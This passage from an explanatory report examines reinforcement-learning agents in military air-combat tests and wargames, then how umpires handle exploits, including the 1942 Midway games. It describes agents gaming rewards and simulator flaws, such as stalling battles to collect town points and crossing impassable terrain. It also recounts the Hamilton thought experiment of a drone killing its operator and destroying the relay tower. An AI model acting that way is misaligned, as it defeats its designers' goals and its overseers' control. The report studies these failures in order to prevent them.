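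A developer can put such a rule into the reward by penalizing violations. But an agent may still break the rule if doing so earns more reward than the penalty removes, and it may behave differently in situations that training did not cover. The X-62A therefore also had limits outside the agent's control. Its "safety trips", a system that dates from the 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. Two pilots on board could also disengage the agent.

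A newer system takes over more gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter between the pilot or agent and the aircraft's controls. It works in three steps:

1. From the aircraft's present state, the filter predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, began now.
2. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path, for example the lowest height above a minimum altitude.
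3. While the margin is large, the pilot's command passes unchanged. As it shrinks, the filter mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre, and at the limit the backup replaces the command entirely.

In fourteen tests over five flights on the X-62A, the filter kept a human pilot within limits on altitude, acceleration and location, even when the pilot tried to break them. The method can supervise an agent in the same way. The filter does not depend on the reward the agent learned from, so an error in the reward cannot disable the limits. But the filter relies on predictions from a model of the aircraft, and an error in that model could put the limits in the wrong place.

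### What the flights show

The Defense Department counts 21 ACE test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, though Air & Space Forces Magazine says 21 took place before the dogfights began. The Air Force article *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and updated the flight control laws overnight. They could also load changes while the aircraft waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air.

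This speed helped the engineers correct differences between the simulator and the aircraft, but it also meant that the flights tested a series of agents rather than one finished agent. The pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, which is good evidence that the agents, limits and crew worked as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about how often any one agent would fail. Even if a single unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at the 95% confidence level.

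The results of the dogfights are secret. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Hefron cites national security as the reason and says that the purpose was to show that such tests could be safe. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He attributed this to reaction times, since a person needs a few tenths of a second to react and a computer needs almost none. In 2020, however, Falco beat agents that adjusted their controls five times as often, so reaction time does not explain the difference between those agents.

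The published distances suggest that the tactic that won in 2020 was not available in 2023. In the live nose-to-nose fights, the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet. Under the old damage formula, a head-on attack that stops at 2,000 feet does only 16% of the damage of one that continues to 500 feet. An agent would have needed other skills to win under these conditions, so a win would be stronger evidence of good flying than the 5–0 result. Without the scores, an outsider can't tell whether an agent won.

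In live flight, the weapons were still simulated, and the agents still did not have to find the enemy. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, explains that the agent on the X-62A received the opponent's state from the opponent instead of through sensors. That state may consist of fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data per second. The 2023 flights therefore tested the flight model and the safety rules but provided little information about the gun or the sensors.

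### What goes wrong between simulator and aircraft

Hefron acknowledged differences between simulated and live results without giving details, but other projects have published some. Lockheed's agent had trouble even when it moved from one computer to another. Pope and colleagues found that different graphics processors gave slightly different outputs from the same network, by about one part in a million. The agent made fifty decisions per second, and the differences grew until a win could become a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training. The model of combat had not changed between computers, so the win had depended on details far too small to matter to a pilot.

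*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) trained a policy for a small uncrewed aircraft in a simulator that ended each episode when the interceptor reached its target. Real flights continued past that point, and the policy had never learned what to do next. In three of six flights against a stationary virtual target, the aircraft passed through the target's position and then manoeuvred violently to find it again. Earlier flights had also supplied position data only 10 to 20 times a second, although the policy had trained with data arriving 40 to 50 times a second. The interceptor did reach the virtual target, so most of its flying transferred from the simulator.

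In autumn 2025, test pilot students and Lockheed flew agents that had learned to dodge missiles. According to Aerospace America, the project, Have Remy, began with dozens of agents in simplified simulators with randomly varied conditions, then moved the best through increasingly realistic ones. At least five reached the X-62A for about half a dozen flights. Most of their manoeuvres were familiar, but one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, a wide outside turn that lifted the crew out of their seats.

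A pilot would avoid that manoeuvre because it is unpleasant and unusual, so it may be a useful discovery. It may also exploit an error in the missile model. The flight could not show whether it does, because the missile was simulated. A real aircraft can perform the turn, but whether it would escape a real missile depends on how realistically the simulated one steered. The participants said they had set out to test whether the agents' flying would transfer to a real aircraft, rather than whether the agents would survive, and they judged the transfer a success. Lockheed, quoted in The Aviationist (2026), describes new monitoring software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its simulated performance. This software would detect a difference in flying but miss an error in the missile model, because the same model was used in the simulator and in the air.

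In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A did some of its own sensing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet during eight flights. The agent used an infrared sensor and locked onto the target itself, whereas in the 2024 dogfights people locked on while the agent flew. Intercepting a jet is easier than fighting one, but it tests whether the agent can gather information that earlier agents were given.

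### Fighting beyond visual range

Search's own simulator shows on a small scale how much that information matters. In one task, an autopilot steered a simulated F-16 around enemy missile sites to a safe point. It did so reliably with a correct map, but flew into range of the missiles when the map was out of date and the aircraft's sensors failed to detect the change. The flight control worked properly, and more practice with the correct map would not have revealed the problem.

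DARPA's current programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is meant to deal with such uncertainty. Search describes its subject as combat among several aircraft whose agents see only part of the situation. AIR uses F-16s from a related programme, VENOM, which adds an autonomy kit to standard fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was controlling one of them in flight, under human supervision. In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) described combat beyond visual range as the next step. At that range the pilots can't see each other, so they rely on radar, other sensors and long-range missiles.

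Public research simulators model sensors very simply. In *B-ACE* (Kuroswiski, Wu and Passaro, 2024), a radar detects every enemy within a region in front of the aircraft that reaches 50 nautical miles and is 60 degrees wide and high, and none outside it. A real radar's performance also depends on the target and on interference, and Search adds that warning receivers raise false alarms and infrared sensors lose their targets. Errors in range matter a great deal at air combat speeds. If the real radar reached 20% farther, two aircraft approaching each other at B-ACE's top speed would detect each other 28 seconds earlier, which is more than half the 50 seconds that a missile flies in the simulator.

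The missile model depends mainly on that time limit and a top speed of 3,600 kilometres per hour. If acceleration and altitude are ignored, a missile can travel 50 kilometres. It can hit an approaching aircraft from 67 kilometres away, but it can't catch one that is more than 33 kilometres ahead and already flying away at top speed. Turning away from a missile is a real and sensible defence, but B-ACE also gives each agent a running estimate of the enemy missile's range against its own aircraft. An agent can therefore learn to turn at the last safe moment. A pilot who had to guess the range would turn earlier. If the real missile flew for 55 seconds, an agent that relied on the estimate would be shot down.

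Kuroswiski and colleagues say that B-ACE is not very realistic and offer it for comparing learning methods, for which its simplicity is an advantage. Such a simulator is less suitable for learning tactics. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2023) proposes using self-play to produce new tactics and eventually outperform real pilots. Both sides in self-play have the same radar and missile, so a tactic that depends on the 50-second limit would look just as good however many more times they fought.

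VENOM could let engineers compare a simulated radar with a real one in flight. Its F-16s carry operational equipment, and the plan is to build the agents' observations from what that equipment detects. Checking the simulated missile is harder because a crewed aircraft can't be the target of a live shot.

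## Rewards and fixed opponents: learning agents in ground and naval wargames

The air combat agents had to aim at a moving aircraft before they could score. In many ground and naval wargames, a learning agent can score without fighting well. It may collect points that the designer meant only as hints, such as points for holding a town on the way to the enemy. Or it may learn a scripted opponent's patterns and win by a method that would fail against any other opponent.

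### A town that pays by the turn

Suppose a Blue agent attacks a Red force on a hex grid. The battle lasts at most 40 turns and ends early if Blue destroys the last Red unit, which earns Blue 100 points. An untrained agent almost never does this, so the designer guides it by adding 5 points for every turn in which Blue holds a town on the road to Red's position. A competent Blue can take the town on turn 10 and destroy the last Red unit on turn 12.

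Blue then holds the town for three turns and earns 15 + 100 = 115 points. If it takes the town and leaves Red alone, it holds the town for 31 turns and earns 155. It does best by reducing Red to one helpless unit and waiting until turn 40 to destroy it, which earns 155 + 100 = 255.

Learning algorithms usually multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, for each turn the agent waits for it. With one Red unit left, finishing now earns 105 points and finishing next turn earns 5 + 105γ, so waiting earns more whenever γ is above about 0.952. A common value is 0.99. Lowering it to 0.95 would end the delay, but a win on turn 40 would then be worth only 14 points on turn 1, and the agent would neglect any plan whose rewards came late. In experiments cited by Goecks and colleagues, Boron and Darken found that the discount factor also affected whether agents massed their units or used as few as possible.

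A better repair is to pay for changes in the situation instead of for time spent in it. The designer gives each situation a value Φ, here 5 while Blue holds the town and 0 otherwise, including after the battle ends. Each turn's hint is then

hint = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation).

Without discounting, Blue gains 5 points when it takes the town and loses 5 when it gives the town up or the battle ends. The hints always add up to zero:

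| Plan | Original reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy Red on turn 12 | 115 | 100 |
| Hold the town, never finish | 155 | 0 |
| Hold the town, destroy Red on turn 40 | 255 | 100 |

With γ at 0.99, the quick win is worth 90 points at the start and the late one 68, so the agent has a reason to finish. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this method, called potential-based reward shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. If the commander values the town for its own sake, its value belongs in the final score, for example as 50 points for holding it when the battle ends.

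### When staying away scores as well as a perfect attack

The Naval Postgraduate School, an American university for officers, built a simple hex-grid simulator called Atlatl for AI experiments. According to *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024), Atlatl's score is based on kills, losses and control of urban areas, which represent all operations to seize and hold ground.

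Cannon and Goericke (2021), in *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained Blue agents in Atlatl against scripted Red forces. In the simplest scenario, two Blue units attack one Red unit that never moves. Blue gained one point for each point of strength that Red lost and lost two for each that Blue lost. In the best possible attack, both Blue units arrive next to Red on the same turn, Red's single shot removes 50 points of Blue's strength, and Blue then destroys Red. Blue gains 100 points and loses 100, for a score of zero. Because never attacking also scored zero and a clumsy attack scored less, agents trained on such scores learned to avoid Red.

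The two officers responded by ignoring all negative rewards. In most scenarios, they also multiplied the positive rewards by the share of Blue units still alive. Penalties can also slow learning. In a navigation task described in Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, an agent that knew only its own position needed 2.5 million steps to learn when it lost points for invalid moves, and 300,000 when it did not.

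The new reward led agents to attack, but it did not penalize damage as long as no unit was lost. With three Blue units against two Red ones, some agents coordinated their attack badly and took extra damage, which lowered their game score but not their reward.

Cannon and Goericke also added a town and varied its value over a 20-turn game. At 60 points a turn, all five agents bypassed Red, occupied the town on turn 11 and collected 600 points. At 20 points a turn, the best plan was to destroy Red first, for 100 points, and then hold the town for six or eight turns, depending on which Blue unit Red shot at. Three of the five agents found this plan. The other two went straight to the town and earned about 60 points less. If six and eight turns are equally likely, bypassing Red becomes the better plan at about 33 points a turn.

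Cannon and Goericke expected the bypass because they had worked out the best plan for each value of the town by hand. Whether it is an exploit depends on whether a real commander would value the town that highly. The agents also kept earning reward for the town after Red was destroyed, so they had no reason to keep Red alive. Hand calculation was possible only because the scenarios were tiny, but when twelve Blue units fought six Red ones, Cannon and Goericke could not tell whether the agents' plans were the best available.

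### When the opponent starts to move

One script in the thesis made Red withdraw whenever two or more Blue units stood next to it. An agent that always approached in pairs could destroy this Red without losing any strength. Using the same approach against a Red that stood and fired meant losing at least 50 points of strength.

Cannon and Goericke then trained a Red agent as well. Its opponent was a Blue agent that had trained against a stationary Red. Once Red moved, Blue encountered positions it had never seen in training, and it acted at random for the rest of the experiment.

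Their next Blue agent trained against a Red that moved at random 40% of the time. It learned to respond differently to different Red positions but was still easy to beat. One Red agent learned to meet it in the town, where Blue usually failed to return fire despite having cover and two units to Red's one. Two other Red agents occupied good defensive ground and never attacked. In a larger version, two more Red agents moved south whatever Blue did, and the researchers suspected a mistake in their own code. These trials clearly show that the Blue agents failed, but they provide little evidence of how well Red had learned to fight.

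Ballard (2022), in *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning*, tried to measure how a change in opponent affects a trained agent. Blue first learned to defeat a stationary Red, and Red then learned to defeat that Blue. Ballard then made Blue choose a random move either 25% or 75% of the time and ran 100 battles. Over 304 repetitions of the whole procedure, Red wiped out Blue in an average of 32% of these battles, but in 180 repetitions it never did.

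Ballard concluded that Red was fairly resistant to changes in Blue's strategy, because the amount of randomness made little difference with two of the three learning algorithms. But the report compares two altered versions of Blue and gives no win rate against the original. Without that rate, a Red that never won may have failed to adapt to the changes, or it may never have learned to beat any version of Blue. Random moves also probably weaken Blue, whereas a human opponent would change plans to do better.

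In *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, van Oijen and Toubman (2021) warn that an agent can overfit the simulator it trained in. They found that some military simulation packages become inaccurate at the faster-than-real-time speeds that training requires, so an agent may learn errors that exist only at those speeds.

### The Army's artificial commanders

The US Army Research Laboratory used a scenario called TigerClaw, in which a Blue force must cross a dry riverbed with few crossing points and defeat the Red force on the other side. Goecks and colleagues first built it in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, by giving the game's units the speeds and weapon ranges of tanks, infantry and artillery. Blue earned 10 points for crossing the riverbed and lost 10 for going back, so a unit could not collect points by driving back and forth. Blue also earned 10 points for each Red unit destroyed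 and lost 10 for each Blue unit destroyed.

The agent trained in 8,000 battles against the game's built-in opponent, which follows hand-written rules. In 100 test battles, the agent scored slightly higher than a human player had in ten, with fewer Blue losses. Both faced the same kind of opponent, so the comparison is fair for that kind of opponent, but it does not show how either would do against a different Red.

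The team also built TigerClaw in OpSim, a simulator made for military planning. In this version, Blue earned 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and half a point for damaging one, and lost the same amounts when its own units were destroyed or damaged. It also lost 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre between a unit and its goal. Battles in a later version of the experiment lasted about 300 steps, long enough for a unit that stayed 10 kilometres from its goal to lose 30 points. Red had only 13 units, each worth 1 point if destroyed.

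After 212,000 battles, the OpSim agent lost an average of 0.4 units per battle and destroyed 8.4 Red units. A commander that followed rules written by military experts lost 4 and destroyed 5.4. The agent fought only with its tanks and armoured infantry and kept vulnerable units out of the battle.

These experiments also produced the clearest exploit in this group of studies. In early runs, an agent used a flaw in the simulator to move armoured vehicles across impassable terrain. The reward did not reveal the exploit, and Goecks and colleagues observe that people often discover such behaviour only by examining the trained policy. They do not report how much the exploit helped the agent, but in a scenario built around a few crossing points, a flaw like this could remove the commander's main problem.

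In *Peering Through the Fog of War*, Park, Logie and colleagues (2022) continued the OpSim work. They warn that a reward for destroying the enemy and avoiding losses can teach an agent to avoid battle altogether. Their reward therefore also penalised units that were away from their goals and units that moved when they had no goal. Over two weeks, Blue fought about a million battles against a Red plan written by a person.

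Recordings from training show that after 30,000 battles Blue relied on attack helicopters, and after 420,000 it had learned to call for artillery fire. It finally sent a tank company along a northern route to avoid detection and strike Red's artillery. In ten test runs it destroyed the whole Red force.

The recordings show how Blue won, but not whether the northern route would work against another Red plan. Park and colleagues had also let both sides learn, but found the results hard to analyse because the strategies kept changing. They add that training exposed unexpected behaviour in the simulator, but do not describe it.

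*Artificial intelligence (AI)–enabled wargaming agent training* (Rinuado, Leonard and Morey, 2024) describes earlier work by Army engineers that trained Red agents to show "credible behavior" in a maritime planning wargame. *Enabling understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) agent wargaming decisions* addresses how to explain such an agent's choices. Credible behaviour is useful for training staff, but it is a poor test for exploits, because a fleet that takes advantage of a gap in a faulty radar model may still look professional.

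Experiments with real boats avoid the errors of simulated movement. In *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, Beason, Novitzky and colleagues (2024) test teams of uncrewed vessels against each other on the water. Teams still win by the rules of capture the flag, so an agent could exploit the scoring.

### A Red force that won 91% of its campaigns

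*Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a NATO-published paper by Chance, Pender and colleagues, describes Red agents trained to show British planners how an enemy might respond to their plans. In the main scenario, Blue's tanks advance on two bridges under the protection of fighters and missiles, and Red must destroy the tanks before they arrive. A Red unit earned one point for each Blue unit it destroyed. When Blue's last tank was destroyed, every surviving Red unit earned another point. Each step also carried a small penalty.

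After 17,587 training episodes against a superior Blue force, Red won 91% of 200 test campaigns, compared with 27% for a plan written by a person. Blue did not learn, and the campaigns ran in RET, the simpler of the study's two simulators, which leaves out fuel, fatigue and morale.

To find out why Red won, the team studied maps of where each unit spent its time and played back whole campaigns. Red's fighters gathered in the south-west to shoot down a Blue aircraft on its way to destroy the ground station that supplied Red with satellite reports. The Red aircraft assigned to attack Blue's air defences waited at the edge of missile range until they could all attack together.

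Both tactics make military sense, but both may depend on something the simulator kept fixed. The fighters could wait in the right place if the Blue aircraft always came the same way. Waiting at the edge of missile range was safe because RET gives each weapon an exact maximum range. Red could also earn more reward by destroying the air defences before the last tank, because destroying that tank ended the campaign. A good commander might choose the same order. Playback cannot show which of these explanations is correct. Chance and colleagues report no test against a different Blue plan, so the 91% applies to one Blue plan in one simulator.

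The paper's other scenario used Command: Modern Operations, a more detailed simulator that several armed forces use. Red had to defend a stretch of coast against a Blue force that followed a fixed plan. Red earned 0.5 points for a move, 5 for an attack, and 100 for a win, plus 1 for each of the 10,800 steps left unused when it won. A step spent attacking therefore earned 5 points and reduced the bonus for a quick win by only 1. As with the invented town, an agent that could keep attacking without ending the battle would gain points by prolonging it until it ran out of ammunition. The paper reports no such behaviour.

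The team trained another agent on "curiosity" alone, a reward for reaching situations that the agent had failed to predict. It earned nothing for winning, yet it won about 71% of its campaigns, compared with 67% for an agent trained on the designed reward. An agent trained on both won 85%. The team trained only one agent of each kind, so the small difference between the first two could be chance. Blue's plan was probably easy to defeat, though, since an agent with no reward for winning won most of its campaigns.

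### Replacing the script

In *Achieving Intelligent Behavior in Multi-Domain Electromagnetic Warfare Environments Through Neural Network-Informed Search*, Ganger and Leal (2022) trained agents by self-play in a game where each side tries to get more messages to its own receiver than the enemy does, while jamming the enemy's channels. The agents' reward depended only on whether they won or lost.

Three separately trained agents each won all 20 of their games against a scripted player. But one of them lost all 40 of its games against the other two, so its perfect record against the script did not show that its strategy was strong. When the two stronger agents played each other, whichever played Red won every time. Red started with half a point to prevent draws, and that half point probably decided all 20 games.

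The agents also learned a trick for getting messages past a jammer. One unit prepared to send on one channel while its partner listened on another, and the enemy could jam only one of them. The agent then moved both units to the free channel and got a message through before the enemy's next turn. A jammer that could cover both channels or react during the message would defeat the trick, but neither side faced one in self-play. The trick resembles the NAVTAG officer's use of shorter turns as a missile warning.

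Self-play can also produce exploitable strategies. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), agents trained by plain self-play for Generals.io, an online game about capturing territory, became overly aggressive. An agent trained with potential-based reward shaping for land, armies and castles beat the plain version in 71.9% of games, and adding a varied population of opponents raised this to 78.4%. The final agent ranked among the top 25 human players. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) then reached superhuman play in the same game by rewarding only the final result and training only against the current policy, so the earlier failure was not an unavoidable result of self-play.

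How much self-play helps depends on how much the opponent affects the agent's task. *PillagerBench* (2025) tested an agent based on a language model in two team contests in the video game Minecraft. In one, where the opponent had little effect, 15 episodes of self-play improved the agent's average result against a set of scripted opponents from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind. In the other, the average fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind after 20 episodes, because the agent had specialised in beating itself.

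Varying the script is an easier option. Goecks and colleagues describe an air defence study in which the attackers' routes and formations were either fixed or random. The learning agent won more often than human experts in both cases. Varying the routes prevents an agent from memorising a single route, but the enemy still doesn't look for the agent's weaknesses.

Chinese researchers have also tried to make wargame agents practical for large forces. Ballard describes a 2020 method by Wang and colleagues in which one network chooses whether a unit moves or fires and another chooses the direction. Once one unit has learned to steer, the others can use a copy of its direction network. This saves a great deal of training, but if the first unit has learned to cross impassable terrain, the others will do the same.

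### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of a military agent exploiting its reward is a thought experiment. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its human operator sometimes forbade a strike, so the drone killed the operator. When the trainers penalised this, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. After news outlets reported the story as a real simulation, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run the experiment.

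The reasoning behind the story is sound. If the drone can destroy ten sites and the operator forbids three, it earns seven points by obeying and ten by killing the operator. With a large penalty for killing the operator, the drone can still earn the last three points by destroying the tower. Rewarding only approved strikes would remove the motive, because the drone could earn nothing more after losing either the operator or the tower.

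However, a simulated agent could discover any of this only if the simulator let it attack the operator and the tower. The agents in the Army and NATO studies chose from short lists of moves and attacks, and their human supervisors were not part of the game. Recent agents that can write code have more options because they can also act on the software that runs a test.

The real cases on the public record are much less dramatic. They consist of armoured vehicles on impassable terrain, some unexplained simulator behaviour, rewards that discouraged attack, and agents that failed when their opponents changed. None of these studies reports how far an agent's win rate fell after someone corrected the flaw it had used, and none traces an exploit into a real military plan. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchy* (2022), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, explores how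 an intelligent opposing force can cause a wargame to fail. The Army team gave the armoured vehicles a single sentence, which suggests that teams usually fix the flaws they find early and write little about them. The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence that exploits are rare.

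## How umpires respond to an exploit

Engineers who catch a learning agent driving armoured vehicles across impassable terrain can stop the training run, correct the simulator and start again. Umpires of a game with human players have less freedom, because a restart may take days, some players may outrank them, and they often suspect a flaw without being able to prove it.

### Six possible responses

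Suppose that, in the invented strait, the umpires suspect that Red's boats sank the six warships by using the five-minute gap between detection checks.

Umpires who suspect an exploit can let the result stand. Every later event then still follows from the players' moves and the known rules, so an analyst can trace causes afterwards. But if the suspicion is correct, the rest of the game builds on an error, and the side that used the exploit will use it again. This response suits a test of a concept when the umpires have only a hunch, because such a test is meant to produce unwelcome results.

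If umpires overrule the result, they replace the six sinkings with a number they find plausible, perhaps two. Play continues without delay, which suits training. But nobody can check the new number, and the umpires have used their own beliefs about small boats to settle a question the game may have been meant to answer.

Umpires can record the result and restart, which keeps the evidence and gives Blue's staff its fleet back. This suits an event that has to serve both training and testing. However, restarting takes time, and Blue now knows about the boats, so a second attack loses its surprise and tests how well Blue copes with a threat it expects.

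A repair removes the cause of an exploit. For example, engineers would make the simulation check for detection every second. Repairs work best between games, when there is time to test them. They matter most before a long series of games or another million training episodes. A hurried repair can open new loopholes, as Lenat said the 1982 *Traveller* rules did.

The umpires may instead restrict the player, for example by banning boat attacks. Such a ban is quick to announce, but it also prevents attacks by boats hidden among fishing vessels, which might work in a war. A narrower ban on timing a dash around the detection check would leave that tactic available. Restrictions are easiest to justify in live exercises where forces could collide.

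Finally, the umpires can script the rest of the game, as the control group did in 2002. Every unit then practises its task on schedule, which is enough for a rehearsal, but the scripted part of the game provides no evidence about who would win.

The umpires can combine these responses, but they need to save the original result first, because most of the other steps destroy evidence.

### What professional guidance says

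The UK Ministry of Defence tells umpires to intervene as little as possible when they adjudicate, so that the game stays centred on the players' decisions. Its handbook gives the game controller, who runs the event minute by minute, the final say on routine decisions. The Ministry also wants outcomes, and the reasons for them, to be open to scrutiny.

In *Improving Operational Wargaming*, a monograph for the US Army's staff college, Hanson (2016) says umpires may change an outcome only to serve another legitimate objective of the game or to correct a gross error. They must document the change and justify it. Hanson thinks changing the outcome often does less harm than failing to record what caused the original result.

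*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) collects further advice from the wargaming literature. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) advises umpires to state how confident they are and why, compare several methods of adjudication, and let others challenge their rulings. It also recommends rotating the umpires. The German armed forces' handbook calls for rulings that are quick, consistent and clearly explained. Explaining a ruling in full slows play, but an umpire can write one line at the time and complete the entry that evening.

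In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025), Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, wargamers at the US Naval War College, worry more about computer models than about umpires. They argue that players can debate a human ruling, but that people often accept a model's output without question. They also fear that players who face an algorithm will try to "beat the machine" instead of the enemy. Like the designers at IDA, they would run models mainly before the game, to prepare tables of likely results. During the game, they would use models to work out which sensors detect which units, because that depends largely on physics.

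Their argument depends on umpires giving reasons and players feeling free to dispute them. By most accounts, neither condition was met in the best-known case of an umpire overruling a wargame.

### The Midway games of 1942

In early May 1942, the Japanese navy held war games aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse its plan to capture Midway, an American atoll in the Pacific, and destroy the aircraft carriers that came to defend it. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the fleet's commander, had championed the plan, and his chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, was the chief umpire.

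Two rulings became notorious. In one game, Red's carriers arrived earlier than expected and badly damaged the Japanese carriers with an attack from the flank. According to Hanson, an umpire called the move "impossible", moved Red's carriers and replayed the turn. In the other incident, Red sent land-based bombers from Midway. The umpire, Lieutenant Commander Masatake Okumiya, rolled the dice, counted nine hits and declared the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga* sunk. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which sank only the *Kaga*, and that ship reappeared in a later game.

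In the real battle a month later, American carrier aircraft destroyed both ships and two more Japanese carriers. The U.S. Navy's *H-006-1*, an official overview of the battle, states that the Red player did "exactly what Nimitz did" (Admiral Chester Nimitz was the American commander), which would mean that the umpires disregarded an accurate warning.

In the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), museum curator Rob Doane defends the ruling on the bombers. In the actual battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers and hit nothing, because high-altitude bombers could not hit a warship manoeuvring at speed. Dive bombers did the damage. The nine hits in the game therefore came from either an error in the bombing rules or an extraordinary dice roll, and even the three Ugaki allowed were too many.

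Doane also doubts that the incident happened as told. He traces the story to one eyewitness, the naval airman Mitsuo Fuchida, whose post-war book criticised the Japanese high command. Historians have found several false statements in the book, including a claim that the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching a strike when the dive bombers arrived.

Hanson points out, however, that Fuchida's co-author was Okumiya, the umpire whom Ugaki overruled. The book therefore has a second witness, although not an independent or impartial one. The story of the flank attack does not depend on Fuchida's honesty, because Hanson's sources for it are the Japanese officer Masataka Chihaya and the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, both severe critics of Fuchida.

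If both incidents happened, the umpires treated an artifact and a sound tactic the same way. Ugaki's number of bomber hits was closer to the truth than the dice result. But the museum's account gives as reasons for the ruling that the Americans would not be so aggressive and that the carriers could defend themselves, and neither reason concerns the accuracy of high-altitude bombing. Ugaki could have reduced the hits and still asked what dive bombers would have done.

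The "impossible" ruling is harder to defend. The plan assumed that the American fleet would be at Pearl Harbor, would leave only after the attack on Midway began, and would need three days to arrive. If all of this was true, Red's carriers could not have been where the player put them. But the umpire was using the plan's own assumptions to reject a test of the plan. The umpire could have seen the value of playing out an early arrival without guessing that the Americans were reading Japanese radio messages.

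Some of the warning did get through. Yamamoto asked what the carriers would do if the American fleet caught them while their aircraft were away attacking Midway. A staff officer answered with a slogan meaning roughly "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto then told Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, to keep half of the level bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes. Hanson reports that Yamamoto gave this order only verbally and that the carrier force did not follow it.

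The same navy had responded better to an unfavorable result eight months earlier. In a September 1941 game of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Red's patrols found the Japanese force, and Red disrupted both waves of aircraft and sank two carriers. The staff accepted the result and changed the plan so that the carriers would approach from the north at high speed overnight. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to the overconfidence that followed months of victories. The earlier games were useful, but they did not forecast the attack accurately. Japan lost a carrier in the game of the revised plan and none in the real attack.

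### Why an umpire may want a particular answer

In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) studies how wargames can deceive the people who rely on them. In Hanson's summary, the pressure comes from the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor who asked for the game. In the Midway games, Yamamoto was Ugaki's superior, the host and the plan's chief advocate. The games were also the last step before the emperor approved the plan on 5 May.

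The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook describes a business game whose sponsor applied the same pressure but did not overrule the result. FMC, a maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned a game about merging with a division of General Dynamics. The result favoured a different partner. The head of FMC repeatedly told the team to think again, but it got the same answer when it replayed the game under different assumptions. He finally accepted the result and asked why nobody had told him that the merger was a dumb idea. "Because it was your idea, boss," an employee replied. The replays strengthened the finding because nobody changed the results.

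Schedules and live troops can bias an umpire's ruling even if everyone is honest. When transport aircraft must soon leave, as in 2002, a ruling that delays a landing causes problems immediately, while the harm from a misleading result comes later and usually falls on someone else.

The UK handbook recommends that sponsors keep an open mind and that game directors protect their teams from unwarranted criticism. Both remedies rely on the goodwill of the people who create the pressure. Downes-Martin's more practical proposal, in his earlier article on adjudication, is to analyse the umpires' behaviour in the same way as the players'. An analyst could, for example, count how many changed results favoured each side. Both of the famous Midway rulings favoured Japan, but two rulings made by fair coin toss would both favour Japan a quarter of the time. The count is informative only if the umpires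 log every change.

### The record a reader should demand

Someone who was not in the room needs four things for each changed result: what the model or dice produced, what the umpire ruled, why, and which conclusions depend on the ruling. For the Midway bombers, the surviving accounts allow only a partial entry:

| Entry | What is known |
|---|---|
| Raw result | Nine hits; *Akagi* and *Kaga* sunk |
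| Ruling | Three hits; *Kaga* sunk, *Akagi* at most slightly damaged |
| Reason | Nothing written at the time; later accounts mention confidence in the carriers' defences |
| Conclusions that depend on it | Probably that the carriers could protect the landing and that the plan needed no change |

Umpires should record the dice roll, the table and the positions of the forces with the raw result, so that another analyst can repeat the calculation. In giving the reason for a ruling, they should name the error they suspect and the evidence that would prove the ruling wrong. On 8 May, days after the games, three American bombs hit the carrier *Shokaku* in the Battle of the Coral Sea and put it out of action for at least three months. If the umpires had written in a ruling that carriers could defend themselves against aircraft, the staff would have had a specific assumption to reconsider. The commander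 from the Coral Sea reported to another game on 25 May, but Hanson found no sign that anyone looked at the plan again.

Epstein suggests also reporting how many rulings each conclusion depends on. If Blue's success depends on one changed result, a reader can restore the raw result and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### How a language model produces a ruling

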